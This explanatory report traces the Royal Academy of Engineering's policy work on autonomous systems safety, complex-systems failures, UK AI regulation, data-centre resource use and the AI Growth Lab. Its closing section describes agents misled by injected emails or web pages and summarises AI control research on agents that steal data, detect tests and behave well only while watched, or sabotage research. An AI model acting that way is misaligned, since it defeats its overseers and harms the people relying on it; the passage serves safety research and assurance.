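Real-world tests can start on a track with dummies and move to streets with a safety driver. They reveal things that nobody thought to simulate, such as a pedestrian who waves a van through. But they are slow and expensive, and the most dangerous events rarely happen during a trial.

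Runtime verification checks the van while it is working. If fog cuts the clear view to 15 metres, a separate monitor can apply the stopping formula and hold the van to about 24 mph. This covers conditions the developers didn't test. It will not help if the van's software wrongly classifies the crossing as empty despite a clear view, unless the monitor has its own sensor.

In *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) described P2817 in June 2026 as approaching completion after six years. In *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) expected it to be published before the end of the year.

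A common objection to relying on standards is that established companies tend to write them. Large manufacturers can afford the years of mostly unpaid meetings that drafting takes, but start-ups usually can't. The resulting standards may favour the established companies' existing products, or require paperwork that only they have the staff to produce.

The main risk with standards written mainly by researchers seems to be that companies will ignore them. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, an account of how the fail-safe standard developed, came mostly from people at universities and research institutes. One of them, Michael Fisher, also sat on the NEPC's working group, and the speakers who presented the standards at the workshop had worked on them. The discussion therefore began with people who already believed in the standards.

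The participants saw this danger too. Regulators had little time to learn about new standards and tended to treat autonomous systems like traditional ones. Some industries would adopt standards only from a rival body, the International Organization for Standardization. Andrew White of the Office for Nuclear Regulation said that the office does not tell companies which standard to use. It asks for evidence that the system is safe, and for ordinary software it expects that evidence to rest mainly on deterministic behaviour.

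The workshop proposed training for regulators, more cooperation between them, and pressure from public bodies that buy such systems. Pressure from buyers is the most promising, because companies that want a contract have a reason to read the standard. Later in 2023, the NEPC discussed regulators' skills again in its response to the government's AI white paper.

### Safer Complex Systems

The van could do well on all five kinds of evidence and still be dangerous, for example if its operator cut the budget for cleaning the cameras and no regulator thought it was their job to check. The Academy's Safer Complex Systems programme deals with failures of this sort. It is part of Engineering X, an international collaboration that the Academy founded with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity. The Chemical Engineer's *Engineering X outlines strategy for the profession to lead on safety* traces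 the idea to a report on global safety challenges that the foundation commissioned in 2018. The £5 million programme began in spring 2019 under a board chaired by Dame Judith Hackitt, who had led the government's review of building safety after the Grenfell Tower fire.

In December 2019 Engineering X commissioned a University of York team led by McDermid to work out what a safe complex system is. McDermid and colleagues call a system of any size complex if some of its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who knows the parts and how they interact. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and form elaborate moving patterns. The example does not quite fit the definition, since anyone can predict the patterns by running the rules. But it shows that there may be no quicker way to predict what a system will do, and nobody knows all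 the rules of a hospital or a road network.

The team's framework has three layers. Governance covers laws, regulators and standards. Management covers the organisations that build and run the system. The task and technical layer covers the equipment and the people who use it. In each layer, the framework traces how the causes of complexity lead to consequences and then to "systemic failures", which arise from the system as a whole rather than from one broken part. A tyre that bursts because of a manufacturing fault is an ordinary failure, while the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were systemic because the software, the pilots and the regulator's decisions combined to create the danger.

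Controls can interrupt this path during design or operation. Design-time controls include hazard analysis, safety cases and backup equipment. Operation-time controls include monitoring, investigating incidents and rehearsing for emergencies. The team gives operation-time controls more weight than traditional safety engineering does, because nobody can design out behaviour they did not foresee. Some systems also had no designer and formed as separate parts became connected. The final category, exacerbating factors, makes control harder and includes the lack of a coordinating authority.

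The 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the layers apply to a vehicle. An Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. At the technical level, the software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. At the management level, Uber relied on a single safety driver, who was watching a video. At the governance level, Arizona had welcomed such tests with little supervision. McDermid and colleagues describe the result as a transfer of risk to the pedestrian, who had never agreed to it. In *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, the York team later warned that engineers who concentrate on the vehicle alone may miss problems like these.

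### A shortage of masks

The York team's most detailed example is the supply of masks, gowns and other protective equipment in Britain and the United States during the first three months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The causes included a worldwide surge in demand, different national standards for masks, and uncertainty about how the virus spread. One consequence was confusion over what hospitals could use. The American government first rejected masks made to the Chinese KN95 standard and then accepted them. Suppliers were also unsure whether to honour export contracts. The systemic failure was a widespread shortage, which led staff to reuse equipment and exposed them to more risk.

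Most of the design-time controls failed. Some authorities had let their stockpiles run down, and British planners had not properly included social care. Hospitals had emergency contracts, but some were with overseas suppliers whose own countries now needed the masks. Such a contract works well in a local emergency, when one customer needs extra stock, but much less well when every customer calls on it in the same week. No hospital could have discovered this by checking its own plan, which is a good reason to look at the whole system.

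The controls that helped during the crisis were largely improvised. Factories switched to making medical equipment, universities donated supplies from their laboratories, and volunteers sewed scrubs at home. Slow approval of new products, transport problems and staff sickness made the response harder.

The example relies heavily on press reports from the time, and the team does not present it as a full analysis. It also shows the framework's main limitation. Sorting events into categories afterwards is much easier than predicting which control will fail, and the framework gives no way to decide whether to spend the next pound on a bigger stockpile or a second supplier. The team acknowledged that the framework was suitable for describing systems but would need more explicit links between its elements before anyone could use it for analysis.

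### What the programme has produced

In September 2020, 131 people from 20 countries discussed the framework at an online workshop. The programme page for Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems* lists 18 case studies by authors from universities and industry, along with work on governance and on systems approaches. The University of York has applied the framework to aviation, including the growing use of autonomy. Guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, also draws on it. The IET contributed to the NEPC's transport study, so this is adoption among the Academy's usual partners. The framework's influence would be more impressive if a regulator had changed a decision because of it.

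The programme was due to run for five years, until 2024. In August 2026 Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems resources* still described it as one of five live programmes, though the reports there are mostly from its early years. Engineering X's recent paper on AI, *Harnessing AI for a safer world*, came from a different part of the collaboration. It recommends that AI developers set up systems for reporting errors and forums for learning from past accidents, as engineers in older industries have done.

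## Advice on AI regulation, resource use and trials, 2023 to 2026

### The AI white paper

In March 2023 the government set out its plans for regulating AI in a white paper. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own sectors: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on new AI white paper*, Nick Jennings welcomed the principles as consistent with the NEPC's work on autonomous systems. The NEPC's response to the white paper drew on the roundtable of June 2023. The Academy lists that response under February 2024, the month the government replied to the consultation.

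The National Engineering Policy Centre considered whether organisations should have to disclose that they are using AI. It saw some value in a reliable mark on text from a language model, because a doctor who knows that a model wrote a letter can read it more carefully. A label on a driverless car would be much less useful, since it would not tell the passenger how the car might fail. Often the important fact is that a computer made the decision, whether or not its software counts as AI.

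Contributors to the roundtable suggested that developers publish their safety cases. Readers would learn what could go wrong and what the developer had done about it, and other developers would have an example to copy. The obvious objection is that companies in fierce competition won't want to publish details that rivals could use. One contributor replied that public bodies should take the lead. That would work for a transport authority that had built its own system, but a hospital that had bought one might not have the right to publish the details.

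The government also asked whether the law should require regulators to have regard to the principles. The NEPC doubted that this would change much, though it accepted that a duty could help. One Fellow had talked to many regulators, especially the Health and Safety Executive, and found that they wanted guidance on AI and would probably adopt the principles anyway. This is one person's impression, and it may not hold for a regulator that is short of money and has to drop some voluntary tasks.

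The NEPC's stronger point was that regulators would need skilled staff to carry out a legal duty. Regulators had little understanding of machine learning and competed with industry for the few people who understood it. The NEPC repeated the 2022 workshop's call for training and cooperation. In February 2024 ministers announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills and tools, but did not give the principles statutory force. Split equally among a dozen regulators, that would be less than £1 million each.

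The NEPC also insisted that "AI safety" should cover physical injury and death as well as online harm, a reasonable concern for people who work on trains and surgical robots. The government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on the misuse of the most capable models and the loss of control over them. Physical accidents, such as a delivery van hitting a pedestrian, were not a central concern.

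Britain still has no dedicated AI law. Ministers will seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing one, and hope to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to secure that agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The NEPC argued in 2023 that Britain could not sensibly write its own technical standards for products that cross borders, but that it could decide for itself how to apply international ones, which does not require waiting for a treaty.

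### Models and systems

Contributors to the roundtable wanted the government to specify whether "safety" meant the safety of an AI model or of the system around it. The NEPC defines an AI-enabled system as a model together with the settings in which people deploy it, its interface and, often, a human decision-maker. Engineers can judge a model by its accuracy, but to judge a self-driving car they have to count its accidents and the people killed or seriously injured, then work out what part the AI played.

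An illustrative example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a diagnostic aid is 95% sensitive, so it detects 95% of ill patients, and 95% specific, so it correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. A hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 1 in 100 is ill:

| | Patients | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 95 true |
| Healthy | 9,900 | 495 false |

Only about one alert in six is correct. Staff who see this many false alarms may start to ignore some alerts. If they ignore two in five at random, they act on 95 true alerts only 57 times, so the system catches 57 of the 100 ill patients even though the model hasn't changed.

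If the hospital bought a better model with 99% sensitivity, it would catch two more patients, assuming staff kept ignoring the same share of alerts. If staff instead ignored only one alert in five, it would catch 19 more. A clearer screen or an extra nurse might achieve this, but a regulator who examined only the model would not consider either.

### Language models and public opinion

In September 2023 the Academy submitted written evidence on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The evidence addressed what Britain needed to do over the next one to three years to prepare for the models' opportunities and risks. The committee had asked whether the white paper dealt adequately with them and whether regulators had the expertise to respond. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024),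 lists the Academy among more than 100 contributors of written evidence, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. John McDermid, from the NEPC's working group, gave oral evidence, but as a York professor and the chairman of a software company.

The committee concluded that ministers had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should pay more attention to the technology's opportunities and near-term risks. That suited the Academy, but the committee heard from so many witnesses that it would be hard to attribute the conclusion to any one of them.

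In 2016 the Academy urged the government to start a public dialogue on AI. Since March 2024 it has held its own events, the People's AI Stewardship Summits, where members of the public meet people who work with AI. The second, in Glasgow on 9 October 2024, covered healthcare and education. The Academy also filmed members of the public answering questions such as how they could trust AI. People who give up a day to discuss AI are unlikely to be typical, so meetings like these are better for identifying concerns than for estimating how common they are.

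### Energy, water and data centres

The summits ran alongside Engineering Responsible AI, a programme meant to counter polarised and exaggerated claims about the technology. It has published interviews with engineers and the five-layer taxonomy of AI, which has hardware at the bottom. Its most substantial report, *Foundations for environmentally sustainable AI* (February 2025), is about what that hardware consumes. The Academy produced it with the IET and BCS under the NEPC's name, and it proposes five steps:

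- Extend mandatory reporting to cover data centres' energy and water use, carbon emissions and recycling of electronic waste.
- Share information about environmental costs along the supply chain, so that customers can compare AI services.
- Set environmental requirements for data centres.
- Reconsider how much data organisations collect, move and store.
- Use government investment to favour more sustainable AI.

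In *Engineering sustainable AI*, Natasha McCarthy, who had compiled the 2009 report on autonomous systems, told Stonestreet that AI is "fundamentally a physical, engineered system". In early 2024 the International Energy Agency had estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, and that this might exceed 1,000 by 2026, roughly what Japan uses. In April 2025 the agency estimated that data centres alone used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use about 945 by 2030. The two forecasts cover different things, and electricity use is difficult to estimate partly because companies have not provided complete figures.

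This makes reporting the most useful of the five steps. Large British companies already disclose their energy use and emissions, but a company's total does not show what one data centre uses. Operators also need to report energy and water together, because a rule that covered only electricity might push them towards evaporative cooling, which can save electricity but uses more water. According to InstMC's *Engineering Responsible AI*, the report held that data centres can use less water and fewer critical raw materials, but that government must set the conditions.

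Ministers were more interested in building data centres. Their AI Opportunities Action Plan, published a month before the report, promised more public computing power. They also created an AI Energy Council of energy and technology companies, the closest they had come to addressing the problem. Sir John Lazar welcomed both in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy President responds to AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The council can help to find power for data centres, but it does not replace a duty on companies to publish what they use.

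### The AI Growth Lab

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) asked for views on an economy-wide regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which some rules are adjusted. The Academy replied in January 2026, supporting the idea mainly because some machines fall under several regulators at once. For example, a robot that carries linen around a hospital may have to satisfy medical-device rules, NHS governance and data protection law, with much the same documents needed each time. A central Lab could agree on one trial with all the regulators concerned, but it could also become another layer of bureaucracy and leave people unsure who had the power to stop a trial.

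In *AI Growth Lab*, the Royal Academy of Engineering complains that some regulators seem to require deterministic evidence of behaviour in every scenario, which is mathematically unachievable for certain learning systems. For example, a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The makers of a robot that has to recognise a patient lying on the floor can't test every possible image. They also can't prove that the robot will always succeed, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can define in pixels what such a patient looks like.

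The Academy's experts said that designers instead restrict machines to low speeds and fenced areas, or have a person approve each action, which can be too slow and expensive. They said designers also avoid improving software after a regulator has approved it, because any change may mean starting the approval process again. The response names no regulator that makes impossible demands, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from the rules and how much from companies' fear of them.

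The Academy wanted temporary flexibility in how companies produce evidence, and not in how well they protect people:

| | What could change during a trial | What would stay |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The format and timing of evidence | Basic protection for the public, workers and critical infrastructure |
| Data | Over-strict readings of the law that keep realistic data out of tests | Lawful and fair use, security, and safeguards for sensitive and children's data |
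| Updates | Full re-approval after every minor change | An agreed operational design domain, control of changes and monitoring afterwards |
| Permission | Temporary permission where the law is unclear | Defined safety limits and a way to stop the trial |

Equality duties, cybersecurity requirements, workers' rights, intellectual property and ways for people to complain would also stay in place. Users would have to give informed consent. A patient can agree to let the robot bring medicine, but a visitor who meets it coming round a corner has no chance to consent, and neither did the pedestrian killed in Tempe. The response does not deal with such people separately.

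The proposal on updates also has a weakness. Retraining the robot to recognise a new kind of trolley might seem minor, but could make it worse at recognising walking frames. The robot would still be using the same corridors at the same speed, so it would remain within its operational design domain. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but possibly only after someone had fallen. A company would need to repeat its important safety tests after each update, even if it did not have to repeat the whole approval.

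To enter the Lab, a company would need a named senior person in charge, an initial safety case, a plan for returning to the old way of working, and targets to measure the trial against. It would report serious incidents and near misses immediately. After the trial, it would publish a summary of the results and give regulators a technical annex where necessary. This is a sensible answer to the commercial objection of 2023, since rivals would not see the annex. The Academy thought it excessive to make companies stream data continuously to government or publish their source code.

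A successful trial would not prove that the robot was safe, because safety depends on where and how people use it. The first hospital might have wide corridors, staff who had volunteered and the maker's engineers on call, while the next might have none of these. The Academy therefore wanted each trial to begin with a plan for the further evidence and monitoring needed for wider use, and a decision on which regulator would be responsible.

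The Academy took the same view of permanent changes to the law. The government had asked whether a good trial could justify making these changes through a faster process than usual. The Academy accepted this if independent experts had validated the results, the participants were varied, the risks were well understood, and the benefits were clear. Parliament would still have to scrutinise any legislation.

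The current Lab has none of these powers to relax rules. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026), a government announcement of 8 June, set up an advisory version in which regulators help companies understand the existing rules. It began with legal services, which were not among the sectors the Academy had recommended. Applications opened on 3 August. Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) states that applicants will receive no funding, regulatory approval or "safe harbour", meaning protection from enforcement. The government has therefore followed the Academy's advice that taking part should not count as approval, but has not yet tested the Academy's advice on which rules to relax.

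That needs legislation. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that responses to the call for evidence would inform the legislation, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*. In a later answer published by UK Parliament, a minister said that the King's Speech had confirmed plans for a Regulating for Growth Bill and that further details would follow.

### Hospitals and the energy system

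The Academy used its proposals for the Lab again in May 2026, in evidence to a Lords inquiry into why the NHS is slow to adopt new technology. The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Innovation in the NHS* attributes the slow adoption less to the technology than to the need to sell it to one hospital at a time. One company had dealt with 140 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and each had its own process for contracts, data and local checks. Its product took an average of 18 months to reach patients after a clinician requested it. Elsewhere the submission gives the 18-month figure for "companies", but the only detailed account of it comes from this one.

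Funding is another obstacle. One AI tool prevented some intensive care admissions by predicting which patients were likely to deteriorate. But other patients soon filled the empty beds, so the hospital could not identify a saving to pay for the tool. Some clinicians had also told companies to email results as a PDF instead of connecting their software to hospital systems.

The submission proposes that once several trusts have adopted a product, others should accept the same clinical, business and governance case without approving it all again. This would avoid much duplicated work on contracts and data protection. It is riskier for the clinical case because, as the Academy warns, performance depends on context. In the diagnostic aid example, if a second hospital had fewer staff and they ignored three alerts in five, it would catch 38 of its 100 ill patients, compared with 57 at the first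 hospital using the same model. Hospitals could share the evidence on the model and still check how their own staff respond to it.

The Academy wrote a chapter on data for a report published that September by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. In October it responded to a consultation on schemes for sharing customer and business data. It wanted clear standards and safeguards for data sharing, and gave examples from rail and food production.

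In *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero asked where AI could be most useful. It imagined a future in which the "energy system largely runs itself", as quoted in The Stack's *UK gov seeks advice on regulating AI in the energy sector*. Returning to the subject of autonomy in November, the Academy replied that AI should improve particular engineering or operating decisions and bring measurable benefits, and that greater autonomy should not be a goal in itself. It also called for compatible data, ways to take successful projects beyond the pilot stage, and assurance for as long as a system is in operation.

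For example, a program might forecast wind power so well that control-room engineers could buy less backup generation. They could measure the saving before deciding whether to let the program place the orders itself. Letting it do so might save a little more, but it would remove the person who might notice an absurd order. Some jobs on a power grid must be done too quickly for people, such as cutting off a faulty line within a fraction of a second. But the equipment that does this can follow fixed rules, so it needs to be automated but doesn't need to be autonomous.

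### General-purpose agents

A linen robot does one kind of job in a known building, up to a set speed, so its makers can define an operational design domain. Defining one is much harder for a general-purpose AI agent, which can write code, use websites and send messages on someone's behalf. Its users may ask for something its developer never considered. The Academy recommended agents as a priority for the Growth Lab, but did not explain how to define their operational design domains.

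Limiting an agent's permissions reduces some of the risk. If an agent can read a company's invoices but can't make payments, it can't pay a fraudster directly, even if the fraudster emails it instructions to do so. This works without anyone having to predict the agent's decisions. But many useful permissions are broad. An agent that can run code and browse the web can do a vast number of things, and may come across a page that someone has written to mislead it.

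*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) narrows the problem to a hypothetical agent used inside one AI company and one harm, the theft of sensitive information. A team playing the attacker would build versions of the agent that deliberately try to steal data in a replica of the workplace, to see whether the company's controls stop them. The argument depends on three claims: that the team got the agent to attack as well as it could, that the controls work no worse in real use than in the tests, and that the company made cautious predictions from the test results.

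This is recognisably a safety case for a stated setting. The main difference from the van is that an agent might deliberately defeat its safeguards, whereas wet leaves are a passive hazard to the brakes. An agent that detected a test might behave well only until the test ended, so the team builds agents that attack on purpose, because good behaviour in ordinary trials would be weak evidence of safety.

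In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues considered an agent that does AI research and might sabotage it. They proposed training it through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. Their argument would show only that the agent is mostly honest, so it also requires a setting that can tolerate some errors. A laboratory that repeats important experiments might qualify, but a power grid's control room probably would not.

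Neither paper offers a finished case that a regulator could approve, but they suggest that the Academy's approach can work for a particular agent in a particular job. The approach is much harder to apply to a model that a company sells to hospitals, banks and schools, because the developer doesn't know how each customer will use the model and the customers have little access to it.
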